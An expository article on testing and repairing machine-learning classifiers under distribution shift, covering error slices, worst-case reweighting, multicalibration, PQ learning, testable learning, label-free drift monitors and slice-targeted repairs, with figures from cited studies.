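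Broader training data can reduce the problem. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed mattered more than a deliberate change to the model's design in 6 of 30 comparisons of fairness between groups of speakers, down from 23 of 30. However, Ginjala and colleagues tested only one family of models, in English.

### Changing the hair colour

Another way to see what an ordinary test leaves out is to create a shift on purpose. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, took 9,600 CelebA portraits, with equal numbers of men and women and of four hair colours. They trained six networks to label the portraits as male or female, and changed how hair colour was distributed between training and testing. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

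| Change in the test images | Test from the training distribution | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colours missing from training | 97.9 | 87.8 |
| Hair colour goes with the opposite gender | 99.1 | 28.3 |
| A combination of both kinds of change | 97.0 | 67.7 |

The second row repeats the two-feature example with real photographs. In training, some hair colours appeared only on men and others only on women, and the shifted test reversed this pairing. Accuracy fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the networks were mostly classifying by hair colour.

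The first row is more surprising, because hair colour gave no information about gender in that training set. Hu and colleagues found the same effect with handwritten digits. A network trained on 1,000 red digits was 98.9% accurate on other red digits but 9.1% on blue ones, about as good as guessing. Training on the full set of digits, again all in red, raised accuracy on blue digits to 85.8%. A classifier can therefore have a high error rate on a slice missing from its training data even if no shortcut is involved, and more examples of the common kind sometimes help.

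Hu and colleagues chose extreme shifts. When they strengthened the link between hair colour and gender in steps, accuracy fell sharply only near the extreme. The results show that an ordinary test score can miss large drops in accuracy, but not how often shifts this large occur in practice.

### Whether good scores carry over

In the rebuilt ImageNet test, models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. Researchers have seen this pattern, known as "accuracy on the line", in many tests of distribution shift. If the pattern held generally, developers could at least choose the best model with an ordinary test.

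Hu and colleagues suspected that the pattern appears when the shift is small. On their shifted test, which reversed the hair colours, the network that scored lowest on the ordinary test scored second-highest. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* supports a similar explanation and argues that many popular benchmarks leave out the harmful changes in shortcuts they are supposed to test.

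Averages can hide failures in a shifted test too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched several shifted test sets for groups of inputs on which the usual pattern breaks down, and found coherent ones. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, which covers this work, describes chest X-ray models that were among the best at one hospital but the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second, even though their average there still looked good. Because an algorithm had searched for such patients, the figure shows how far the ranking can reverse but is weaker evidence of how often it does.

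Performance on one shifted test set is also a weak predictor of performance on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) compared language models on several shifted test sets and found that, after allowing for performance on ordinary data, doing well on one sometimes went with doing worse on another. Some algorithms try to predict a model's accuracy on shifted data, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current ones fail when subgroups involve a strong shortcut, which is when a developer would most need a warning.

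### Altered copies of the same images

Many robustness tests alter each test image slightly and check whether the classifier still gets it right. A strict version looks for the worst possible change of at most size r:

error = (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) ≠ yᵢ].

Here δ is the change, and 1[…] equals 1 if the classifier f gets the altered image wrong and 0 otherwise. The sum still runs over the n images in the test set. If a tester makes 75 altered copies of each of 5,000 photographs, they get 375,000 images but only 5,000 scenes. A slice with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 still has a 61% chance of being missing from all of them.

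The same limit applies to ImageNet-C, the benchmark that supplied D'Amour and colleagues' pixelated pictures, because it consists of altered copies of the ImageNet validation images. Such tests go beyond the original distribution in some ways, and they revealed differences between the 50 networks that the ordinary test had missed. But the tester chooses the alterations, and they rarely change the attribute that defines a missing slice. For example, adding a little noise to an X-ray doesn't remove a chest drain. Testing classifier B properly requires an X-ray of a collapsed lung without a drain, from another collection or an image generator.

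### An attacker who chooses the inputs

Suppose a website uses a classifier to block banned images. It fails on 40% of banned images with an unusual kind of border, and these make up 1 in 10,000 of the images that people upload. The slice adds

0.0001 × 0.40 = 0.00004

to the average error rate, or 0.004 percentage points. In a million ordinary uploads, about 40 of these images get through. An attacker who discovers the weakness can submit nothing else, and then about 400,000 in a million get through. If the attacker can see which images pass and upload those again, nearly all of them will.

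The average error rate weights each kind of input by how often it occurs. An attacker chooses which inputs to send, so for security the more relevant figure is the highest error rate on any kind of input that an attacker can find and produce. Some rare slices aren't a security problem because their inputs, such as X-rays of a rare disease, are hard to produce on demand.

Some slice discovery methods favour large groups, which suits a developer who wants to reduce ordinary errors but not a security tester. The vintage cars had a SliceLine score of about 6.8. A slice with the same 40% error rate but a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 would score about −491, and SliceLine would not report it even if the dataset contained thousands of examples from it.

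An attacker can also target a specific model. D'Amour and colleagues studied a simple kind of neural network that predicts a number, and showed that for any trained copy, a small shift in the inputs can roughly triple its error. The same shift barely affects another copy that is equally accurate on ordinary data. Inputs that caused one model to fail may therefore not reveal the weaknesses of its replacement.

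### When matched training data prevent learning

*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) proves that, for some classes of functions, the best training distribution differs from the test distribution if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them.

The theorem concerns learning algorithms that run in polynomial time. For some class of functions and some test distribution, such an algorithm can reach any desired accuracy if it trains on a suitable different distribution, but no such algorithm can if it trains on the test distribution itself.

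The proof constructs an example:

1. Take a class of functions that label strings of n bits as 0 or 1. Each function has a secret key of n bits. Anyone with the key can compute the labels easily, but without it they look random. No efficient algorithm that sees only random strings with their labels can predict new labels noticeably better than a coin flip.
2. Choose n special strings and change their labels so that they spell out the key, one bit per string.
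3. Test the algorithm on strings drawn at random from all 2ⁿ possibilities.

An algorithm that trains only on the special strings learns the whole key and can then label every string. With n = 100, drawing all of them takes about 520 random draws on average. An algorithm that trains on the test distribution has only a 100/2¹⁰⁰ chance (about 8 × 10⁻²⁹) of getting a special string on each draw, so even a billion examples would almost certainly include none.

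The special strings have almost no effect on the average error, but they contain all the information the algorithm needs. The theorem therefore rules out the general claim that inputs too rare to affect the test score are useless for training. It doesn't show that a held-out test gives the wrong answer, since a test on random strings would correctly show that the algorithm trained on random strings does no better than a coin flip.

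The example is also artificial, and Pérez-Guijarro leaves open whether more natural ones exist. The example depends on the limit on computing time, because an algorithm with unlimited time could learn the function from a manageable number of ordinary examples. Nobody has shown that image classifiers behave this way.

### When the assumption is reasonable

A good argument for assuming a fixed distribution is that no error estimate is possible without some link between test data and later inputs. A classifier that gets all 5,000 test examples right could get every later input wrong if those inputs were all of a kind that the test never included. D'Amour and colleagues accept that a held-out test's guarantee holds as long as the distribution stays the same. Testers who give up the assumption must replace it with another, such as a limit on how far the distribution can shift, and each alternative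 has its own guarantees and gaps.

Assuming a fixed data distribution is most reasonable when testers can sample at random from the same stream of inputs that the classifier will label. One example is a classifier that checks photographs of parts on a factory conveyor belt for defects. The lighting and the parts change slowly, nobody gains by fooling the classifier, and engineers can label a fresh sample every month to check that the error rate hasn't changed. The average error rate is also a sensible measure there if most mistakes do about the same harm. If one kind of missed defect could cause a crash, engineers should test for that defect separately, even if the distribution never changes.

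A fixed distribution can be broad. A developer can pool images from many hospitals and cameras, which leaves fewer kinds of input untested. When D'Amour and colleagues compared two of their eye-disease classifiers, the predicted probabilities were almost equally reliable on the four camera types used in training, but clearly differed in reliability on a fifth type that was not. A clinic that uses one of the four training cameras therefore has some reason to trust the published test results, although its patients may still differ from those in the test. A clinic that uses the fifth type should label a few hundred of its own images and test the classifier on them before using it.

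## What can be guaranteed when the distribution changes

A clinic with a new type of camera may not yet have labelled images from it, or any images at all. A tester can still bound how badly a classifier will do there, but only by assuming that something stays the same. Most of the known guarantees assume covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. The possible guarantees then depend on whether the tester has only the original data or also has unlabelled inputs from the new source.

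### New mixtures of familiar inputs

With only the original labelled data, a tester can work out what the classifier's error rate would be if the same kinds of input arrived in different proportions. Let e(z) be the error rate on inputs of kind z, and let w(z) be how many times as common that kind becomes. The new error rate is the average of w(z)·e(z) over the original data. If no kind can become more than 1/α times as common, the worst possible mixture consists of the share α of the data with the highest expected error, and the error rate on that subset is an upper limit for every allowed mixture.

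In the earlier test set, 2% of the images showed vintage cars, with an error rate of 40%, and the classifier got 3% of the rest wrong. With α = 0.05, no kind of image can become more than 20 times as common. The worst 5% of the data consists of all the vintage cars plus some other images, and its error rate is

(0.02 × 0.40 + 0.03 × 0.03) / 0.05 = 17.8%.

A website where 40% of the photographs showed vintage cars would reach this figure. The tester has to choose the subset by kind of image, not by individual mistake. A subset of 500 images picked to include all 374 errors would have an error rate of 75%, but no change in the share of vintage cars could produce that rate.

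Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, built a clinical tool called AFISP on this idea. They tested it on a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate outside intensive care, using records of 60,998 hospital stays. They defined the kinds of patient by 91 features, mostly diagnoses. The model's AUC was 0.986 on all patients but 0.919 on the worst 5%. They set the minimum acceptable AUC at 0.944, the score of a baseline model on the full dataset, and the model scored below that on the worst 10%.

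AFISP then describes the patients in the worst subset with rules of up to three conditions. It reported 13 heavily overlapping groups. The AUC was 0.81 for 562 patients with anaemia and lung disease, 0.91 for patients with sepsis, and 0.93 for 3,035 patients who came from a nursing facility. A hospital that treats many such patients would have reason to test the model on them before relying on it. Slice Finder checked all 34,716 combinations of up to two conditions and reported 748 groups, including AFISP's 13. So AFISP mainly saves computing time and produces a list short enough to read.

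Changes in the mix of patients seem to matter in practice. Subbaswamy and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system that performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

AFISP's curve is an estimate, not a strict guarantee. With 91 features, most exact combinations are too rare to average their losses, so AFISP has to estimate the expected loss for each kind of patient with a fitted model, which can be wrong. AFISP also picks the subset with the highest expected loss, and a different subset of the same size could have a lower AUC. A more basic limit is that reweighting can't create cases missing from the original data, so if those data contain no collapsed lungs without a chest drain, reweighting can't make them 20 times as common.

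### Calibration that carries over

An auditor can also correct a model in advance for many possible mixtures of groups. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients are over 60, and a model's predicted risks are on average 5 percentage points too low for them and 1.25 points too high for everyone else. The errors cancel, so the average prediction is right. At a second hospital, where 60% of patients are over 60, the average prediction would be 2.5 points too low. If the auditor had removed the average error in each age group, the average prediction would be right at both hospitals, and at any other hospital that differed only in its share of older patients.

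In general, let w(x) be the density ratio, the probability of input x in the new distribution divided by its probability in the old one. The average residual at the new hospital is then

E_new[f(x) − y(x)] = E_old[w(x)·(f(x) − y(x))].

The right-hand side has the same form as a multiaccuracy test. If w is never above 3, then w/3 is a permissible test, and the predictions of a model that passes it with α = 0.005 can be at most 1.5 percentage points too high on average at the new hospital. Multicalibration gives the same protection at each predicted value. In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) credit this result to Michael Kim and others, who showed in 2022 that a multicalibrated model stays calibrated under covariate shift if its class of subgroups contains the density ratio. "Subgroups" here include weightings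 of the inputs as well as groups that an input is either in or out of. Researchers call this property universal adaptability, because a single correction works for every new distribution whose density ratio is in the class.

The auditor doesn't need to know which of these distributions will occur. But they have to assume that the true ratio is in the class, which nobody can check without inputs from the new source. Ye and Li extended the result to ratios that the class can only approximate. The possible bias then grows with the distance between the true ratio and its best approximation in the class. Their correction can be applied to any existing model without retraining it.

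Wu and colleagues proved that multicalibration with a rich enough class brings a model close to the best possible squared error after a covariate shift, which calibration alone doesn't ensure. But to guarantee a squared error within 0.03 of the best with ten possible predicted values, the theorem requires a typical calibration error below about 6 billionths, which no realistic dataset could confirm. The theorem therefore explains why multicalibration might help, but it can't be used to certify a particular model.

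The subgroups can depend on the label as well as the input, to cover changes in the relation between the two. If the class contains the ratios for all the expected changes, no relabelling of the model's outputs would improve it much on any of them. Choosing such a class requires knowing the possible changes in advance, for example from data collected in several places. Calibration on subgroups that depend on the label can also be impossible. When labels are noisy, no model is calibrated on the group of all inputs with a positive label.

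### Abstaining on some inputs

Unlabelled inputs from the new source reveal kinds of input that the original data lack. In the earlier X-ray archive, collapsed lungs and chest drains always appear together, so classifier A, which relies on the lung, and classifier B, which relies only on the drain, both have zero error. At a second hospital, 30% of the X-rays show either a collapsed lung without a drain or a drain in a patient whose lung has recovered.

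One response is to let the classifier abstain. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call this PQ learning, after the old distribution P and the new distribution Q. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q, and returns a classifier together with a set of inputs it will not label. With high probability, it must achieve

(share of P on which it abstains) + (share of Q that it labels wrongly) ≤ ε.

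Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples in the usual way.
2. Search the same class of classifiers for one, c, that agrees with h on the old inputs but disagrees with it on many of the new ones.
3. Abstain on every input where c and h disagree, and return to step 2 until no such c remains.

The argument assumes that the correct labelling rule belongs to the class and is the same for P and Q. The correct rule agrees with h on nearly all the old inputs, because h learned from them. If h still got many of the remaining new inputs wrong, the correct rule would disagree with h there, and step 2 would have found that rule or a similar one.

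In the X-ray example, suppose the class contains only A and B. If h is B, the search finds A, and Rejectron abstains on the 30% of X-rays where they differ. If h is A, it abstains on the same 30%, even though A would have labelled them all correctly. This is because A and B both fit the old data, and the unlabelled images can be used to find where the two disagree but not to determine which is right.

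The definition limits how often the classifier abstains only on old inputs. On new inputs, the abstention rate can be as high as the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. If a new camera leaves a recognisable mark on every image it takes, this distance is 1, and the classifier may abstain on all the new images.

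PQ learning also needs more data. The VC dimension d measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With n examples, ordinary learning reaches an error of roughly d/n when a perfect classifier exists, but PQ learning reaches only about √(d/n). With d = 100 and a million examples, that is 1% instead of 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate. Imperfect labels weaken the guarantee further. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on 1% of both distributions, the guaranteed total of errors and abstentions can't be much below 10%.

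In a small experiment, a classifier was trained on lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. A version of the algorithm abstained mostly on the capitals. Another test imitated a spammer by repeating letters that the classifier got wrong. A method that judges each input alone would fail because no single copy looks suspicious, but together the copies form a dense cluster that stands out among the unlabelled inputs.

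Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning for systems such as the gender classifiers in *Gender Shades*. A classifier trained mostly on lighter-skinned faces might abstain mostly on darker-skinned ones, which would also be harmful. They recommend collecting more varied training data instead, or not using machine learning at all.

### Rejecting the whole transfer

A tester can also make a single decision about the new source. In testable learning with distribution shift, which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) introduced in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, the algorithm sees the same kinds of data as in PQ learning. It either rejects the transfer or accepts it and returns a classifier. With high probability, it has to satisfy two conditions:

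- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error on the new distribution is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the distribution of inputs has not changed, it accepts.

The main method compares moments, which are averages of single features and of products of up to k features. If any moment of the new inputs differs noticeably from the old one, the method rejects the new inputs. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the labelled data and uses the polynomial's sign as the label. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the moments match, two polynomials that are close on the old inputs are also close on the new ones. The method works for rules that polynomials can approximate tightly from above and below.

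The running time depends heavily on the class. A halfspace is a rule that adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold. When the old inputs follow a normal distribution and some halfspace labels everything correctly, the algorithm of Klivans and colleagues takes about d^log(1/ε) steps, where d is now the number of features. Without a perfect halfspace, it takes roughly d^(1/ε²). For 100 features and ε = 0.1, these are about 40,000 and 10²⁰⁰ steps, ignoring constants and smaller factors. For some richer classes, such as all convex regions, they proved that the time must grow exponentially with d, although ordinary learning is much faster.

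Completeness is also a weak guarantee. No two hospitals have exactly the same patients, so an algorithm could reject every real transfer and still meet the definition. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that the moment-matching algorithms can reject a new distribution even when its total variation distance from the old one is far below ε. They designed versions that accept shifts up to about ε by removing outliers. The same technique gave the first PQ learning algorithms for halfspaces whose running time isn't exponential in the number of features. All these results still require the old inputs to follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal one.

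### The domain adaptation bound

An older approach doesn't accept or reject anything, but limits the error of any classifier h on the new distribution. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives it in this form:

new error of h ≤ old error of h + discrepancy + λ.

Each classifier f in the class disagrees with h on some share of the old inputs and some share of the new ones. The discrepancy is the largest value, across all f, of the new share minus the old share. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of old error and new error that any single classifier in the class achieves.

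The proof compares h with the classifier f* that achieves this lowest total. If h is wrong on a new input, then either f* is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new inputs is at most their rate on old inputs plus the discrepancy. If they disagree on an old input, at least one of them is wrong there. So the error of h on new inputs is at most its error on old inputs, plus the discrepancy, plus the errors of f* on old and new inputs, which sum to λ.

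For the X-rays, λ is zero because classifier A is right at both hospitals. The old error is also zero, and the discrepancy is 30%, whether h is A or B. The bound is therefore 30% for both classifiers, which equals B's error at the new hospital but is far above A's error of zero.

The tester can estimate the old error from labelled data and the discrepancy from unlabelled data, but it cannot estimate λ, which depends on the labels of the new inputs. An algorithm that tries to make the bound small can therefore make it larger. For example, Stavropoulos notes that reweighting the old examples to resemble the new inputs, as some algorithms do, can increase λ by any amount without the tester detecting it. Klivans and colleagues proved that every algorithm for testable learning must allow for an error of about the size of λ when no classifier is perfect.

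The discrepancy is also hard to compute. A modest sample is enough in principle, but the known algorithms take exponential time even for halfspaces and decision trees. Testable learning avoids this by checking moments, which are much easier to compute.

### Shift multiaccuracy

The best classifier that ordinary training can find has an old error of opt, the lowest in the class, so the bound becomes opt + discrepancy + λ. In November 2026, Stavropoulos showed that a different kind of training removes the first term. The shift multiaccuracy error of h is

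max over f of [share of new inputs on which h and f disagree − old error of f].

If the shift multiaccuracy error is small, h disagrees with each candidate f on the new inputs at most slightly more often than f disagreed with the old labels. The definition uses no labels for the new inputs. The new error of h is at most the new error of f* plus the rate at which h and f* disagree on the new inputs. That rate is at most the old error of f* plus the shift multiaccuracy error. The two errors of f* add up to λ, so the new error of h is at most λ plus the shift multiaccuracy error.

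A developer can keep the shift multiaccuracy error low by training h to be multiaccurate on the old data, within a small tolerance. The error is then at most the discrepancy plus that tolerance. If opt is 0.03, the discrepancy is 0.02 and λ is 0.05, the bound falls from 0.10 to 0.07 plus the tolerance. This assumes that both classifiers have the same discrepancy, which may not be true because the discrepancy depends on h. The bound can't fall by more than λ, because λ includes the old error of f* and so is at least opt.

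A classifier with a better bound can still make more errors if the distribution doesn't change. Suppose 97% of the labels are positive, the rest are negative at random, and the class contains only "always positive" and "always negative". Ordinary training picks "always positive", which is wrong 3% of the time. A multiaccurate classifier can disagree with "always negative" on at most about 97% of inputs, so it has to answer "negative" on about 3% of them. Because the negative labels are random, those answers can't be matched to them, and the error rate is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 5.8%. If the distribution might not change at all, a developer could reasonably prefer the ordinary classifier.

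Stavropoulos also used shift multiaccuracy as the condition for accepting a transfer in testable learning. The known algorithms keep roughly the same running times under this condition. For halfspaces with normally distributed inputs, he proved that the running time of any "statistical query" algorithm must grow at least as fast as d raised to a multiple of 1/ε. These algorithms use the data only through averages and include most common methods, so a much faster general method is unlikely.

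### Alarms that need no labels

Hospitals and companies that use a classifier often want a warning when it starts to fail. Labels can arrive late or cost too much, so several recent monitors use only the inputs. The difficulty is reacting to harmful changes while ignoring harmless ones.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called D3M. It gives a neural network a last layer that varies randomly, so the network can produce many slightly different sets of predictions that all fit the training data. For each batch of new inputs, D3M finds the set that disagrees most with the network's main predictions and records the share of inputs on which they disagree. It raises an alarm if that share is higher than in 90% of ordinary batches.

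The researchers compared D3M with Detectron, an earlier monitor that needs the training data and further training for every check. These are the shares of harmful changes that each one detected, in per cent:

| New data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 10 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38 | 69 | 24 | 82 |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 40 | 74 | 37 | 83 |
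| Tissue slides from another hospital | 89 | 99 | 97 | 96 |

D3M is often slightly worse but easier to run. Its results on heart patients varied greatly between repeated runs. On a large set of hospital records, D3M raised few alarms over the years in which performance stayed steady, and it detected the drop in performance when a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 was applied to older patients.

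*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, November 2026) introduces CALD, a monitor for PFNs, a newer kind of network for tables of data. PFNs are trained on millions of synthetic datasets and can then label a new table after reading some labelled rows, without further training. CALD briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its original predictions on a new batch while still labelling a set of old examples correctly. These two goals conflict when the batch resembles the old data. If the network can easily meet both, the batch probably comes from a different distribution, and CALD raises an alarm.

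CALD was tested with two networks on 14 changes, seven of which lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. With the better network for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of the shifted batches in six of the harmful cases and 71% in the seventh. On harmless changes, it raised no alarm at least 92% of the time for four datasets and 76% for a fifth. It raised an alarm on more than 90% of batches for the other two, which were a set of bank records where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, so a bank might welcome the alarm, and a set of diabetes records where accuracy improved.

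These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose a setting for each dataset using batches they knew had shifted, though a fixed setting gave similar results on average. The researchers also explain why no monitor of this kind can perfectly distinguish shifts that lower accuracy from those that only bring new kinds of input. Accuracy falls only if more inputs land where the classifier makes mistakes, but the monitor also responds to shifts among inputs the classifier gets right.

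### When the labels change and the inputs don't

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to predict which patients will die within two weeks, and a new treatment then saves many of the patients the classifier marks as high-risk. The distribution of patient records stays the same, but the correct label changes for 15% of patients. A monitor that checks only the records can't detect this change. If it raises false alarms on 10% of ordinary batches, it will also raise alarms on 10% of the batches that come after the change.

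The other guarantees have the same gap. The inputs haven't changed, so the discrepancy is zero, and the completeness condition of testable learning requires the algorithm to accept. The domain adaptation bound still holds, but only because λ has risen to at least 15%, since any classifier is wrong about each of these patients either before the treatment or after it. The tester can't detect this change without new labels. The formal analyses of PQ learning and D3M rule out such changes by assumption, and Nguyen and colleagues exclude them from what CALD is meant to detect.

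Collecting new labels solves the problem directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 randomly chosen and correctly labelled patients from the new population are enough to estimate the new error rate to within 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence. This requires no assumption about λ, the old data or the class of classifiers. Collecting labels is usually the better choice when it is possible, but privacy rules can prevent it, and some outcomes take years to appear.

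### Large neural networks and simple classes

Worst-case subsets and multicalibration use only a model's outputs, so they apply to neural networks of any size. They protect against new mixtures of familiar inputs, but the guarantees for unfamiliar inputs are much harder to apply to large networks.

The domain adaptation bound holds for any class, but it guarantees little for a very flexible one. A large network can usually distinguish pictures taken by two different cameras. The class of all such networks then contains one that agrees with h on every image from the old camera and disagrees with it on every image from the new one, so the discrepancy is close to 100% for any h. Shift multiaccuracy doesn't help, because its bound includes the same discrepancy. For the same reason, PQ learning with this class could abstain on every image from the new camera. The fast algorithms for PQ learning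 and testable learning from Klivans and colleagues and Goel and colleagues cover halfspaces, small decision trees and similar rules.

A developer can reduce the discrepancy by freezing the network and considering only simple rules on top of its embedding. But λ may then be larger, since one simple rule has to work for both cameras. Embeddings also rarely follow the normal distribution that the fast algorithms assume.

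D3M makes a similar compromise by varying only the last layer. Its formal guarantee applies to an idealised version that searches every classifier consistent with the training data, but the real monitor tries only a random sample of them. Nguyen and colleagues add that for very flexible classes of classifiers, the idealised version would treat most shifts as harmful. CALD has a proven limit on false alarms if the user fixes its settings in advance, but its proof that harmful shifts produce a signal covers only extreme ones. The researchers estimated the condition this proof requires on ten datasets, and none met it. CALD still detected most of the harmful shifts, so the evidence that it works on large networks comes from those experiments rather than the theorem.

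## Repairing classifiers and combining subgroup discovery with other tests

Finding an error slice is most useful if a developer can then fix the errors in it. Most repairs either give the slice's existing examples more weight in training or add new ones. Multiaccuracy Boost instead corrects the predictions of a trained classifier. Extra training and extra data often help by themselves, so a fair test of a repair needs a control that gets the same amount of both without using information about the slices.

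### Rebalancing existing data

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a slice with few examples has little influence on the result. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs in a training set have a chest drain and 200 don't. If a developer gives each image without a drain a weight of 2.5 and each of the others a weight of 0.625, both groups count equally, since 200 × 2.5 and 800 × 0.625 are both 500. The cost is more noise, which the effective sample size measures:

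(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640.

A weighted average over these 1,000 images is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 640. The developer also has to rebalance the images without a collapsed lung, or a drain will still be a clue to the diagnosis.

LADDER, which uses a language model to propose attributes that a classifier depends on, can rebalance data without slice labels. For each attribute, Ghosh and colleagues turn the images' scores into yes-or-no labels, build a balanced set of held-out images, and retrain only the classifier's last layer on it. LADDER then classifies each new image using the retrained layer whose attribute best matches the image.

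The table shows accuracy on the worst group, in per cent. GroupDRO trains a classifier to do well on its worst group, and DFR retrains the last layer on balanced data. Both need people to label the groups.

| Task | Ordinary training | GroupDRO | DFR | LADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water birds | 69.1 | 87.1 | 88.2 | 91.4 |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 62.2 | 88.1 | 87.1 | 88.9 |
| Collapsed lungs without a drain | 60.3 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
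| Breast cancer without calcifications | 69.8 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 76.4 |
| Breast abnormalities without calcifications | 45.6 | 67.1 | 68.1 | 82.5 |

These gains were measured on known weak slices, not on data from a new source. They are large relative to ordinary training, but the advantage over GroupDRO ranges from 0.8 to 15.4 percentage points. Even after the repair, the X-ray classifier missed almost a quarter of the collapsed lungs without a drain. A classifier can also become more accurate on a group that contains only collapsed lungs by giving the positive answer more often, so a hospital would need to know the false alarm rate too.

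Rebalancing probably reduced accuracy on other groups. LADDER's repaired blond-hair classifier had a mean accuracy of 89.8%, while the ordinary classifier that Sohoni and colleagues trained for the same task was 95.7% accurate overall. The set-ups differ, but some loss is to be expected, because a classifier that stops using gender as a clue to hair colour will do worse on the common groups for which the clue was right.

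### Collecting more examples

Chen and colleagues used HiBug2, which finds slices by tagging images with attributes, to choose new training images. They chose images that matched the weakest slices first, and compared the results with adding the same number of random images. For the classifier of five kinds of bear, 500 chosen images raised accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%, while 500 random ones raised it to 81.7%. More data alone therefore accounted for 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained.

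Targeting mattered more for an object detector. Its score, a standard measure of precision on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 65.1 to 68.3 with targeted images and only to 65.5 with random ones. A model that locates people's joints improved from 82.2 to 83.9 with targeted images and to 82.9 with random ones. Chen and colleagues measured all these gains on a separate test set as a whole, so they are average improvements. They don't show whether the weak slices improved, whether other slices got worse, or how the models would do on a new distribution. Zhang and colleagues also report that repairs based on the slices GH-ESD found improved an object detector.

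Gao and colleagues checked more of the possible side effects. They fine-tuned the large image classifier ViT-H/14 on 600 web images, 20 for each of 30 weaknesses that people had found with AdaVision. A control copy received 600 images retrieved with plain descriptions of the same six classes, such as bananas and lemons. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Test images | Before | Plain images | AdaVision images |
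|---|---|---|---|
| Same weaknesses, new images from LAION-5B | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 |
| Same weaknesses, images from Google | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 |
| 19 control topics | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 |
| Five shifted test sets, the six repaired classes | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| Five shifted test sets, all classes | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.2 |

The control topics were other subjects that the repair might have damaged. For example, the classifier had often mistaken lemons next to tea for consommé, and a crude repair could have taught it to stop recognising consommé. Average accuracy on the control topics didn't fall.

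The repair also helped on new distributions, since the shifted sets include sketches and familiar objects in unusual settings. Most of that benefit didn't depend on knowing the weaknesses, because the plain images produced 4.1 of the 6.0 points gained on the repaired classes. On the weaknesses themselves, the AdaVision images produced nearly twice the gain of the plain ones. This is good evidence that knowing the weaknesses helps, but it comes from a single round of repair on six classes. Gao and colleagues warn that smaller models may forget more of what they learned.

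### A repair that created a new weakness

PaliGemma, the vision-language model in the DASH experiments, often reported objects that weren't there. Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned it on 200 misleading images per object, which didn't show the object, and 400 images that did. They kept one cluster of misleading images per object out of training. PaliGemma got every image in those clusters wrong before fine-tuning and 77.7% of them right afterwards, so the repair carried over to kinds of images it hadn't been fine-tuned on.

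However, PaliGemma also became worse at recognising objects that were present. On Objects365, where objects are often small, the share it recognised fell from 69.0% to 56.6%. Augustin and colleagues suspect that the training images with a correct answer of "yes" showed the objects too prominently. When they used Objects365's own training images for its objects instead, recognition rose to 73.0%, but accuracy on the unseen clusters was only 57.6%.

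On the DASH-B benchmark, this second version was 68.0% accurate, compared with 56.4% before the repair. The paper also lists the original model at 62.0% on the same benchmark, with a much higher rate of recognising objects that are present. Against that baseline, the repaired model gained only 6 points and became worse at recognising present objects. Accuracy also fell slightly on the older POPE benchmark, from 87.2% to 86.4%, and on general questions about images, from 70.4% to 69.5%, and captions became slightly worse. Augustin and colleagues compared the repaired model only with the original, so the experiment doesn't show how much fine-tuning on ordinary images would have achieved.

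### Generating the missing examples

When real examples are scarce, a developer can edit existing ones. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to repair a classifier that detects lipstick in CelebA portraits and performed worse on people with red hair, brown skin or a sad expression. An image generator added these attributes to training portraits while following the original outlines, and each new portrait kept the original label. A vision-language model then discarded the 20–30% of new portraits in which the edit had failed or the label no longer fitted.

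Adding 1,000 such images to 80,000 real ones raised accuracy from 90.68% to 91.69%. Images generated from text prompts alone, as in an earlier method, raised it to 90.93%. In the SafeFix experiments, the number of faulty slices (rare slices with accuracy at least a percentage point below average) fell from ten to four.

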